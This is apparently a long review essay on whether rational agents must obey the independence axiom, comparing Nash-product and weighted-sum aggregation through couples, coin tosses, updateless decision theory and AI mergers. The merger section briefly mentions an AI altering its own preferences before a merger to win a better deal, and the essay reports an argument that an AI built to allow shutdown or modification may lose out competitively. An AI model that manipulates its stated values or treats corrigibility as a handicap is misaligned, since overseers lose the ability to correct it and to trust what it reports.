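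The essay answers that some agents have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these never change. This works for a couple who use Machina's scoring, since they never prefer Boston after the news. But it isn't clear why they should care about a chance that has gone. Gustafsson compares this to caring about sunk costs. Having once been able to get something is no reason to choose differently now if the options are otherwise the same.

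*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rational requirements apply to individual actions, not to whole sequences of them.

Gustafsson has another argument, which uses Pareto instead of money. It concerns *ex-ante prioritarianism*, a family of rules that take each person's expected well-being, apply a function that gives less weight to gains at higher levels, and add the results. If we measure well-being by utility, the Nash product is one of these rules, since maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's expected utilities.

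Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and the agent will then choose between two options.

| Coin | Equal option: Alice, Bob | Unequal option: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4, 4 | 9, 1 |
| Tails | 4, 4 | 1, 9 |

Once the coin has landed, no uncertainty is left. The Nash product is 16 for the equal option and 9 for the unequal one, so an agent that maximises it after the toss chooses the equal option whatever the result. But before the toss, Alice and Bob would both prefer a plan to choose the unequal option whatever the result, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5 instead of 4. Maximising the Nash product after the toss therefore goes against their unanimous preference, as adding the logarithms of outcomes did in a single choice.

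A resolute agent avoids this by adopting the unequal plan, whose product is 25, and sticking to it. If the coin lands heads, however, the agent must give Alice 9 and Bob 1 when it could give them 4 each, and it knows that Bob will lose out. Someone who multiplies to protect whoever is worse off may find that hard to accept.

Resolute agents also need to decide when their plan begins. Suppose that, a year earlier, Alice and Bob were equally likely to be the one who would hear about a dream job. If it was Alice, there would be an 80 percent chance of a move worth 10 to her and 2 to Bob, with Boston as the fallback. Their prospects at that earlier date are even. Planning to choose Boston if Bob hears about a job and then loses it gives each of them an expected utility of 5.2, with a product of 27.04. Planning to choose Atlanta in that case gives Alice 5.3 and Bob 5.1, with a product of 27.03.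 The couple therefore choose Boston if they plan from the earlier date, but Atlanta if they plan from the later one.

No starting date is obviously right. If each agent starts from its own first choice, the problem returns when different agents make the choices. For instance, if Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, each would choose the equal option. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, we need to know what expected utility people who might never have existed had then. Gustafsson doubts that they had any expected utility at that time.

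### Can a lost chance still matter?

One reader of Garrabrant's essay found something else strange in the couple's reasoning: Bob has to give up his preferred city just after missing out on the job he wanted most. If either of them deserves special consideration now, it would seem to be Bob.

The best defence of caring about past chances comes from cases in which someone creates the chances to be fair. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. If only future possibilities mattered, the mother would again prefer tossing to choosing, so she should toss again, and so on forever. Most people think she should give Abigail the treat.

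Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why by suggesting that a chance of getting something can have value in itself, and that a 50% chance can be worth more than half as much as the thing. The toss benefits both children by giving them equal chances. If the mother tossed again whenever Abigail won the first toss, Abigail would need to win twice. Her overall chance would fall to 1/4 and Benjamin's would rise to 3/4, so the children would lose the equal chances that the first toss was meant to give them.

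Bradley and Stefánsson apply the same reasoning to a harder case. A decision-maker can give one person a whole unit of some good, or toss a coin between two other people, with the winner getting slightly less than a unit. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, a naive chooser would give the whole unit to the first person instead, because that produces slightly more good. But a chooser who values fair chances knows that switching would take away the chances she had already given the other two. She therefore still wants to follow her plan, and she can predict that she will. They conclude that a preference for fair chances needn't lead to inconsistent choices.

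Preferences of this kind can make information unwelcome. The mother must decide which child has heads before she learns how the coin landed. A couple who can't trust themselves to stick to a plan would get 16.8 if they chose a fallback after hearing about California, but 18.04 if they had to commit to one beforehand, so they would give something up to delay the news. An agent that maximises expected utility has no such reason to avoid free information, and critics treat avoiding it as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this assumes what the critics need to prove, because if it is reasonable to want fair chances, it is also reasonable to avoid information that would make them impossible.

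This defence seems right about the treat, but it is weaker for the couple. The mother creates the chances herself, for the sake of fairness, and her plan settles who gets what, whereas Bob's 80 percent chance came from an employer. If Alice accepted the risk of moving to California in return for Atlanta as the fallback, she may have a claim to Atlanta. If the two never discussed it, as in Garrabrant's extension, it is harder to see what she is owed. The argument is also weaker for a single agent with several values, because it is doubtful that a person's wish for free time can care about having been treated fairly, as Abigail can.

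### Including the missed job in the outcome

Perhaps the couple don't break independence, because "Atlanta" and "Atlanta after losing California" are different outcomes. A single utility function could give Atlanta 3 and Boston 4 if no job came up, and Atlanta 4 and Boston 3 if the couple missed one. Maximising its expectation would satisfy every VNM axiom and lead to the same choices. One of Garrabrant's readers proposed something similar and thought it was a more natural way to combine two people's wishes, because the couple's preferences would then depend on facts about the world and not on their beliefs.

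But the couple's choices do depend on probabilities. With a 5 percent chance of California, they would keep Boston as their fallback, and with an 80 percent chance they choose Atlanta. The job falls through in both cases, so that alone can't explain the difference. To explain it, the description of the outcome would have to include how likely California had been, and the outcome's utility would again depend on the couple's beliefs.

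Redescription is more convincing when the added detail is something people plainly care about. If Bob promised Alice Atlanta, then choosing Boston means breaking a promise and upsetting Alice, which is worse than Boston alone. Thornley makes a similar point about Allais's gambles. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain prize may be especially disappointed, and winning nothing with that disappointment is worse than just winning nothing. People who choose the certain prize for this reason don't violate independence.

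*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if any feature of the situation can count as part of the outcome, no behaviour could violate the axiom, so the axiom can't show that anyone is irrational. To limit what can count, one reader suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns how much it received. Disappointment then can't play a role, so people who still make Allais's choices would be harder to excuse. Another reader said they would make those choices even in this test.

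A third reader noticed a flaw in the essay's case for Allais's choices. The essay argues that a large safety net makes it sensible to take more risk, but in Allais's gambles, people take less risk when most of the tickets pay a large prize under both options, and more when those tickets pay nothing.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think much depends on whether we reject the axiom or include chances in the outcomes. The main point about the Nash product holds either way, since the value of Atlanta to the couple still depends on more than Atlanta itself. Including chances in the outcomes makes the axioms harder to apply. The axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one that is certain to produce "Alice gets the hat after a fair coin toss", but that outcome can't be certain if the toss is fair.

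### Paying Alice instead

Another response is that the couple should have made a better deal. Suppose Boston is worth 2.5 to Bob instead of 2. With an 80 percent chance of California, the Nash product is still higher with Atlanta as the fallback, at 18.04 compared with 17. But if Bob can transfer utility to Alice, moving to Atlanta is wasteful. They could go to Boston and Bob could give Alice 1.25 units, leaving her with 3.25 and him with 1.25. Both would be better off than in Atlanta, where she has 3 and he has 1.

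Garrabrant agrees. If the couple can pay each other, like some of Nash's bargainers, they maximise the product by maximising the sum and dividing it, so they satisfy independence when choosing where to live. Garrabrant had them choose where to spend the rest of their lives because a payment would be unlikely to make up for so large a decision.

The objection does narrow the cases in which breaking independence has any advantage. Businesses that can pay each other have little reason to break independence. A couple with one house, or two people who want the same hat and have nothing to trade, may have more reason to.

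### Do groups have preferences?

Some critics accept that a couple might use the Nash product but deny that this tells us anything about rationality. In their view, only individuals have preferences, and a couple just has a decision rule. Decision rules can be inefficient for good reasons, such as saving time or getting people to report their wishes honestly. One critic cited Harsanyi's theorem to argue that only a weighted sum should be called a group's preferences, and suggested calling Garrabrant's methods "geometric maximization" so that nobody mistakes them for a rival theory of rationality.

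Garrabrant replied by asking whether Bob has preferences and, if so, what the difference is. Bob too has conflicting wishes, and he has to combine them somehow.

Part of this dispute is about words. If "preferences" means rankings that satisfy the VNM axioms, then the couple have none by definition, but that doesn't show that they have chosen badly. The critic's use of Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show this either, because the theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence. Still, the example may not apply to a single person. Two people can have good reasons to accept a rule that neither would use alone, since each needs the other's agreement. The example doesn't show whether the parts of one person need each other's agreement.

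### When every branch is real

The usual reason for accepting independence is that only one of the possible outcomes will happen. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai (2009) described a situation where this reason doesn't apply. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are, or which of several people you are. You can have it even if you know everything else about the world.

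In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep. You and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to have an effective vaccine. Suppose that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work. You and the copy think alike, so you will both press the same button. Pressing A or B gives a 50 percent chance of success, while pressing C guarantees it.

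To you, C is a coin toss between getting vaccine A and getting vaccine B, since you don't know whether you are the original. You prefer the toss to either result, just as tossing a coin for the hat has a higher Nash product than either outcome of that toss. But with the vaccines, both results actually happen, and each affects how much the other is worth.

Wei Dai noted that the conflict disappears if we describe the outcome for both people. Button C then leads to one certain outcome, in which each person has a different vaccine, with no lottery over who you are. The example therefore shows that an agent can't always evaluate its own location separately, but not that independence fails for complete descriptions of the world.

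In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov argued that the point extends to every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. His example was counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. One sceptic replied that you should keep your $100, since paying now can't earn you anything.

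This discussion contributed to *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received any information. In a 2022 comment, quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant argued that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to reject utility theory. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once they have ruled them out. The essay concludes that the most stable agents may be ones that violate independence.

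That doesn't follow from updatelessness alone, because an agent can refuse to update and still satisfy independence when it compares whole policies. Before the toss, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with utility linear in money would choose the policy of paying $100. Wei Dai's first account of updateless decision theory itself used expected utility, although he described this as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematical facts.

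The two cases also differ in whether the policy for one branch changes what happens in the other. Someone who would refuse to pay the predictor misses out on $10,000 when the coin lands heads, but the couple's choice of Atlanta changes nothing in the worlds where they live in California. A couple who maximised the expected product of their utilities could be just as updateless and would choose Boston as their fallback however likely California was. Being updateless lets Alice and Bob carry out their plan without being exploited, but they choose Atlanta because they want their prospects to be fair.

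## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep multiplying?

Alice and Bob can avoid paying to change their plan by being resolute, but then they have to keep caring about California after they have lost it. An agent that can rewrite its own decision rule can more easily find the plan with the largest Nash product once, then replace the product with a weighted sum that leads to the same plan.

### Bargaining once, then adding

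Garrabrant's rescaling theorem makes this possible. As long as the agent can randomise between plans, the plan with the largest Nash product also has the largest weighted sum if each component's weight is 1 divided by its expected utility under that plan. (If the components have unequal bargaining weights, the agent divides each component's bargaining weight by its expected utility instead.) The agent has to find the plan before it can calculate the new weights, but it needs them only for later choices.

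The couple's best plan, California if the job comes through and Atlanta if it doesn't, gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2. Alice's new weight is therefore 1/2.2, or about 0.455, and Bob's is 1/8.2, or about 0.122.

| | Alice | Bob | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | 10 | 2.13 |
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 1.49 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 1.15 |

A fixed-weight agent with these weights goes to California if it can and to Atlanta if it can't. It ranks Atlanta above Boston both before and after the news, so it never has a reason to pay a fee to switch. It satisfies all four VNM axioms. Before the news, it offers Alice and Bob exactly what a resolute agent would, a Nash product of 18.04.

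The weights now replace memory. Bob's weight is low because he expected so much when the couple set it. If they had waited until the job fell through, the Nash solution would have been Boston and the weights would have been equal. The agent therefore has to set its weights before it hears the news, but afterwards it doesn't need to remember how it chose them.

The same move is available after any efficient bargain. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who jointly build a machine and can randomise between policies for it. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, as each player judges them at the start. Pareto optimal policies include serving one player and ignoring the other, so the players still need a bargaining rule to choose the weights.

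This argument relies on the multiplying agent's own standard, not on money pumps or Harsanyi's theorem. By that standard, no successor could be better than the additive one, but a resolute multiplier is equally good, so the agent could switch to adding without loss but doesn't have to. Even a little extra effort in keeping track of lost chances would favour adding, and a wish for predictability might too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their own properties over time, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, but not for agents that multiply.

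### When the weighted sum leaves a tie

The argument has a gap if the best plan lies partway along a straight stretch of the Pareto frontier. Suppose the chance of the California job is only 10 percent. The plan with the largest Nash product then has a random fallback, Atlanta with probability 4/9 and Boston with probability 5/9. Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 2.4, so their new weights are equal. But Atlanta and Boston both have a total utility of 4, so an additive successor is indifferent between them.

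| Fallback | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Boston | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.60 |
| Atlanta 4/9, Boston 5/9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.76 |
| Always Atlanta | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.51 |

*Total utilitarianism is fine* explains the general problem. A rule for combining utilities can single out any efficient point only if it curves more than the frontier does, and a weighted sum doesn't curve at all.

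The usual remedy is to toss the coin before building the successor, an idea that came up in a discussion of merging AIs. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI to act for both, and Dai thought AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do.

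Dai then noticed that two expected-utility maximisers may be unwilling to merge into a single one. Suppose one AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. Each assigns utility 1 to reaching its goal and 0 to anything less. Working together, they could pursue the paperclip goal with a 0.49 probability of success or the staple goal with a 0.51 probability. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities, weighted equally, would always choose staples, so the paperclip maker would have no reason to merge.

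Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. In the Nash solution, each project has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, so the AIs' expected utilities are 0.245 and 0.255. The corresponding weights, 1/0.245 and 1/0.255, make the projects tie. If either project's prospects improved slightly, it would get everything. Instead, the AIs could toss a coin that both trust, then build a successor that wants only paperclips or only staples. The pair would violate independence once, by preferring the toss to either project, and their successor would always satisfy it.

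One defender of additive mergers expects ties to be rare, because most agents have more complicated preferences than these, which make the frontier curved. Critch's proof gives a reason to doubt this, since a machine that chooses among finitely many policies and lotteries over them has a frontier made entirely of straight edges that meet at corners. The couple's best plan is at a corner when the chance of California is 20 percent or more, and partway along an edge when it is lower.

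Critch suggests changing the players' utilities slightly so that the frontier curves. For instance, if Alice and Bob share $100, we could subtract x²/10,000 from the utility of receiving x dollars, which never removes more than one unit. With equal weights, the sum is largest at an even split. But the split is still extremely sensitive to the weights. A weight of 0.501 for Alice gives her about $60, and a weight of 0.505 gives her nearly all of it.

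### Bargaining between possible values

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025; UDT is updateless decision theory) applies the idea of bargaining once to an agent that doesn't yet know what its values should be. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and a machine will find out which before it acts. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose also that, under either set of values, what the machine would have done had it found the opposite matters just as much as what it actually does.

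Before the machine learns what people value, the policy of making whatever they turn out to value has an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. The policy of always making rainbows has an expected utility of ½ × 200 = 100. An updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski instead treats the two possible sets of values as bargainers. Each one's zero point is what it would get from a machine that followed the evidence, which is 100 for the rainbow values and 90 for the puppy values. In this example neither can get more unless the other gets less, so they agree that the machine should follow the evidence.

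Demski points out that the chosen policy still maximises expected utility, but with different starting probabilities, which he calls a fair prior. Here the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19. Under this prior, however, the machine scores about 94.7 whether it follows the evidence, ignores it in favour of either option, or does the opposite of what it suggests. The machine would therefore have to remember the bargain as well as the prior, or it might ignore the evidence after all.

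A reader objected that if both sets of values care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is the right answer because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people have true values, even if nobody knows them yet, and that a policy should serve those values well whatever they are. This defence suits an agent that is uncertain about its values better than one that knows it has several, such as a person who values both income and free time.

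Demski also mentions a weakness that affects both kinds of agent. If two components have exactly opposite preferences, they can't both gain, so at least one factor is zero in any acceptable agreement. This makes the product zero even for an agreement that would help every other component, so the rule gives no reason to choose it.

### An option nobody planned for

The additive successor is guaranteed to match the product only on options the agent considered when it set the weights. Suppose Bob gets the job in California, but before the couple leave, Alice receives an offer in Alaska that neither had imagined. Alaska is worth 20 to her and 0.1 to him. Alaska's weighted sum is 9.10, compared with 2.13 for California, so the fixed-weight agent goes to Alaska. Under a new Nash bargain, the couple would choose between the two at random.

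| Rule | Chance of Alaska | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights from the old plan | 100% | 20 | 0.1 |
| New Nash bargain | 45% | 10.09 | 5.55 |

The fixed-weight agent seems to have betrayed Bob, who agreed to a low weight because he expected to do well in California. Its defenders can reply that the original plan was incomplete because it didn't cover the Alaska offer. Suppose the couple had known there was a 1 percent chance of the offer. Planning to accept it would have raised Alice's expected utility from 2.2 to 2.38 and lowered Bob's only from 8.2 to 8.12, increasing the Nash product from 18.04 to 19.31. As long as the chance was below about 40 percent, the best complete plan would have been to go to Alaska whenever the offer came.

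Surprises could also favour Bob. If the unexpected offer had been worth 0.1 to Alice and 20 to him, its weighted sum would have been 2.48, and the fixed-weight agent would have taken it. Before either offer arrives, both people might reasonably accept a rule that favours whoever stands to gain more.

This is a good answer to the charge of betrayal, but it requires a probability for something nobody had thought of. Updateless agents have the same difficulty. According to *open minded updatelessness*, always following the plan that looked best in advance works well for well-defined problems that the agent thought likely, but in some senses the agent doesn't learn. A compromise is to let the agent revise some of its starting probabilities when it becomes aware of new possibilities. Alice and Bob would then have to agree on how likely the Alaska offer had been after it had already arrived. Bob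 would benefit from a high estimate, and Alice from a lower one.

The old plan also leaves the weights partly undetermined. The couple would choose California, then Atlanta, with any weights that treat one unit for Alice as equal to between one and nine units for Bob. The weights from the Nash product make it about 3.7 units. An unexpected offer worth 4 to Alice and 5 to Bob would beat California at that rate but lose at a rate of 2, so two additive agents could agree on the whole plan and still disagree about the offer.

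So an agent that expects many surprises has some reason to keep the ability to bargain again. But if it bargains from scratch each time, its choices together can leave both components worse off than a plan would have, as happened with the agent that chose the equal option after every coin toss.

### Keeping the parties separate

Richard Ngo, a researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, made a broader case against additive mergers in 2025. Ngo proposed *coalitional agency*, the idea of treating agents as coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and applying the same theory to a mind, a company or a country. The parts of such a coalition keep some control over decisions instead of having their values combined into one weighted sum.

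Part of Ngo's case concerns trust. If two agents toss a coin to decide whose utility function their successor will have, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement, so it has a strong reason to break it. More generally, once two agents have merged, neither can separately protect its interests.

Ngo also worries that agents may lie about their utilities. To build a weighted sum, they have to know each other's utilities, and often they can only ask. Multiplying has the same weakness. When Alice and Bob shared $100 and Bob's utility was the square root of his money, the Nash solution gave him $33.33. If he pretends to value money linearly, he gets $50. Ngo prefers procedures in which each party does best by following the rules, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose.

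The Alaska offer illustrates the third concern. Agents can't bargain in advance over every decision they will face, so Ngo suggests that they bargain over how to make decisions. They might use a prediction market to combine their beliefs, auctions to decide who carries out a plan, and votes to choose what to aim for. For the votes, Ngo favours the random ballot that Newberry and Ord proposed for their moral parliament, in which each voter's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes.

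A random ballot encourages honesty but can be wasteful. In the square-root case, Alice and Bob would each vote to receive the whole $100. With equal shares of the vote, Alice's expected utility is 50 and Bob's is 5. The Nash solution gives them 66.67 and 5.77, so both would prefer that solution if they could trust each other's reports.

Critics of Ngo's proposal made the same point about waste. If two AIs can merge however they like, they should choose a merger on the Pareto frontier, and all of those maximise a weighted sum, perhaps after a coin toss. One critic also thought Ngo had misjudged what the two cake-loving agents in his example would want. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of day. On one, the merged agent can make either three cakes for Alice or two for Bob, and on the other, either two for Alice or three for Bob. If it always serves whoever can have three, each person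 expects 1.5 cakes a day. If it splits its effort evenly, each expects only 1.25. People whose utility is linear in cake will prefer the first policy, even though one of them gets nothing each day.

Ngo accepted this for ideal mergers but doubted that real agents can make them. A marriage could be perfectly efficient if one partner made every decision and gave the other's wishes their proper weight. But few people would agree to it, because nothing would ensure that the partner in charge kept giving those wishes any weight.

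Dai replied with an idea credited to Tim Freeman. Two AIs could jointly supervise building a new one, check that it runs the code they agreed on, and then hand over their resources and shut down. Ngo answered that this works if the code contains an explicit utility function, but not if it is a neural network that neither side can interpret. An AI might also change its own preferences before the merger to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it doesn't get cake. Dai suggested that the other side could use historical records to work out what the AI originally wanted.

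For one agent with several values, the arguments about trust and honesty are weaker. An agent that can examine itself may be able to read its components' utilities directly, and no component can leave with the resources after losing a coin toss. Both problems are harder for humans, who often don't know how much they want something and may abandon a resolution to rest more during a busy week. The argument from unforeseen decisions applies to one agent as much as to two.

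### Does competition favour adding?

Even if an agent would like to keep its values separate, doing so might make it less competitive. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs may coordinate much more easily than humans by combining their utility functions. An AI that can't merge with others would then be at a disadvantage. For example, the essay says that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with an AI that lacks this design.

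In the discussion with Ngo, Dai also concluded that if expected-utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents, including humans, have an incentive to become expected-utility maximisers themselves. They might do so to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it, possibly before they understand what their utility functions ought to be.

Ngo thought that agents merge more easily when others can read their goals, whether or not they maximise expected utility. A company that exists to raise its share price can merge with another more easily than a democracy can join a foreign power. Ngo also hoped that existing agents would cooperate to reduce the pressure to simplify their goals, since few of them want that. If Ngo is right about readable goals, an agent that maximises a Nash product with known components and zero points might merge as easily as one that maximises a weighted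 sum, since two weighted products can combine into a larger one.

Anna Salamon, in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, doubts that every mind grows into an expected-utility maximiser as it becomes more capable. Salamon suspects that several simple patterns can reinforce themselves, and tentatively offers an economy as an example, because economies become more powerful over time even though they can violate independence. Suppose some people fear a flood and spend their savings preparing for it. If no flood comes, they have less money and so less influence on what the economy produces. The chance of a flood has therefore changed the economy's priorities in dry weather, which breaks independence in the same way as the couple's chance of California did.

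Salamon admits not knowing of any mathematical account of how an economy could protect itself from thieves and armies, or of how an expected-utility maximiser could stop parts of its mind from adopting new goals. The economy example shows that a system can violate the independence axiom and still thrive. But nobody designed the economy to have consistent preferences, and it can't decide to rewrite itself, so its survival is only weak evidence about an agent that can.

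### Contracts that complete a ranking

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that groups like this do have a reason to become single utility maximisers. In its example, the two share a pizza. Someone occasionally offers them a different one, and either can veto the change.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
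| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair therefore have no preference between anchovy and either of the other pizzas, though both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would have to give all three pizzas the same utility.

The vetoes also lower both people's expected utility. Suppose the pair are equally likely to start with mushroom, in which case someone will offer them anchovy, or with anchovy, in which case someone will offer them pepperoni. With vetoes they keep what they have, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they sign a contract in which each gives up one veto, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 and 2. When one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can choose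 at random which vetoes to give up, so that their chance of ending with anchovy stays the same and some of their chance of mushroom shifts to pepperoni. A group that keeps signing such contracts until none would help ends up with a complete ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their argument. The two parties to the contracts must agree about which offers are likely. These parties ignore the future when they accept or veto a pizza but plan ahead when they sign contracts. A pizza's value for later swaps can also change as they learn more, so they may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

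The argument counts against groups and people whose values can veto each other, but not against the Nash product, which already ranks every pair of options. In this essay, a utility maximiser is an agent with a complete and consistent ranking of pizzas. The proof doesn't show that the agent must rank lotteries by their expected utility, and the contracts may depend on a random draw. The essay also leaves open which contract the group will sign, a bargaining problem that the Nash product could solve.

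### Parties with different beliefs

Fixed weights also fail if the parties disagree about the facts. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

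A robot that maximises the same weighted sum after seeing the cake can't carry out this bet. Depending on its weights, it always gives the cake to Alice, always gives it to Bob, or always splits it, unless some of these options tie. To follow the bet, it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it saw. If the cake looks red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

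Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy must shift its weights in this way, as though it were settling bets between the players. Weight moves between them much as money moved between the Kelly bettors, according to how well they predicted the coin. After three such red cakes, Alice's weight would be 729 times Bob's. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum again. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the paper, also contains this result.

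This usually favours adding when one agent has several values, because the agent's wishes for income and for free time draw on the same beliefs. Moral theories may be an exception, since some include their own view of how the world works. Critch notes that someone who follows a Pareto-optimal mixture of such outlooks would come to favour the values attached to the better predictions, and that this might feel like discovering a moral truth. It would still be odd for a person to care less about animals because a theory that gives them moral weight had led to a bad forecast about something else.

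### Multiplying probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, try to say when smaller agents would benefit from forming a larger one. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities for what it will bring about, and take the utility of each outcome to be the logarithm of its probability. They chose this measure because training makes a language model assign high log-probability to its training text. Agents combine by *logarithmic pooling*, which multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, with weights β₁ and β₂ as exponents, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

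P(outcome) ∝ P₁(outcome)^β₁ × P₂(outcome)^β₂

Suppose Alice would choose pasta with probability 75 percent, curry with 24.9 percent and fish with 0.1 percent, and Bob's probabilities are the same except that curry and fish are swapped. Pooling with equal weights gives pasta about 96 percent and curry and fish about 2 percent each. Alice's expected utility, by her own measure, rises from −0.57 to −0.44, and so does Bob's by his. If they averaged their probabilities instead, fish would get 12.5 percent and Alice's expected utility would fall to −1.25.

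Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some members without harming others, and that pooling can't either when there are only two outcomes. In the two-outcome case, suppose two agents give one outcome probabilities x₁ and x₂, with x₁ < x₂. The pooled probability lies between them. The first agent gains from the increase only if x₁ is above one half, and the second gains from the decrease only if x₂ is below one half, which can't both be true when x₁ < x₂.

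With three or more outcomes, every member of some groups can gain, as Alice and Bob do, but in other groups no choice of weights makes everyone gain. Splitting an agent into parts that pool to the same probabilities doesn't change the result for the larger group. But a part can lose even when the agent it belongs to gains. In the paper's example, a person may benefit from joining a productive group while the part of them that wants to sleep does not.

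Alice's "gain" from pooling is measured against how she acts alone, when the model has her choose at random. Pooling helps her by making her choices less random. By her own measure, she would do best by always choosing pasta, which gives her −0.29, and no pool could improve on that. An agent that already picks its best option would not have this reason to join.

Logarithmic pooling also differs from the Nash product. It multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome. Because utility here is the logarithm of probability, the larger agent's utility for each outcome is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed weights. A single agent that combined its several values this way and then maximised expected utility would be an ordinary additive agent that satisfies independence.

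## What do experiments with people and learning systems show?

Philosophers and economists usually defend adding or multiplying with axioms or a few invented cases, and readers often disagree about the cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead gave people in the United States randomly generated problems. They counted how often the answers matched the option with the largest sum and how often the one with the largest product.

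### Three groups and three proposals

Participants imagined that a local health department was choosing between three proposals. Each proposal would help three groups of 33 people by different amounts. Depending on the version, the benefit was a shorter wait for an appointment, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". One problem involved these savings on a visit:

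| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, but the product favours proposal three. Such conflicts are rare. If every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the two rules disagree in 162 of 19,657 possible problems. Moore and colleagues picked 18 of those 162 at random, made four versions of each with different kinds of benefit, and showed each version to three people, which gave 216 answers.

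The experiment ran four times, once with numbers alone and three times with charts. One chart showed the sum as the area of bars, and another showed the product as the volume of a box. Some participants saw both charts. The experiment also included problems in which the two rules favour the same proposal, as a check.

| Charts | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose neither | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agree |
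|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |

Random guessing would pick each proposal a third of the time. Participants chose the proposal with the highest product more often than that in every version, and the one with the highest sum less often. The area chart, which displays the sum, produced the most answers that matched the product, so participants weren't just picking the biggest shape.

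The answers given without charts are less reliable. Even when both rules led to the same proposal, only 42 percent of those answers matched it, so many participants probably found the numbers confusing. The participants were also unusual, since only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a chart-reading test. In a second set of problems, with benefits from 1 to 101, the two rules led to different proposals about 17 percent of the time, and participants again favoured the product.

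### Other rules that fit the same answers

The experiment is stronger evidence against adding than for multiplying. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum that subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups, with the penalty given a weight from 0 to 1. Where this rule and the product disagreed, participants favoured the product. But when the weight was 0.2 or 0.3, both rules led to the same proposal in every problem, so the answers can't show which rule people were following.

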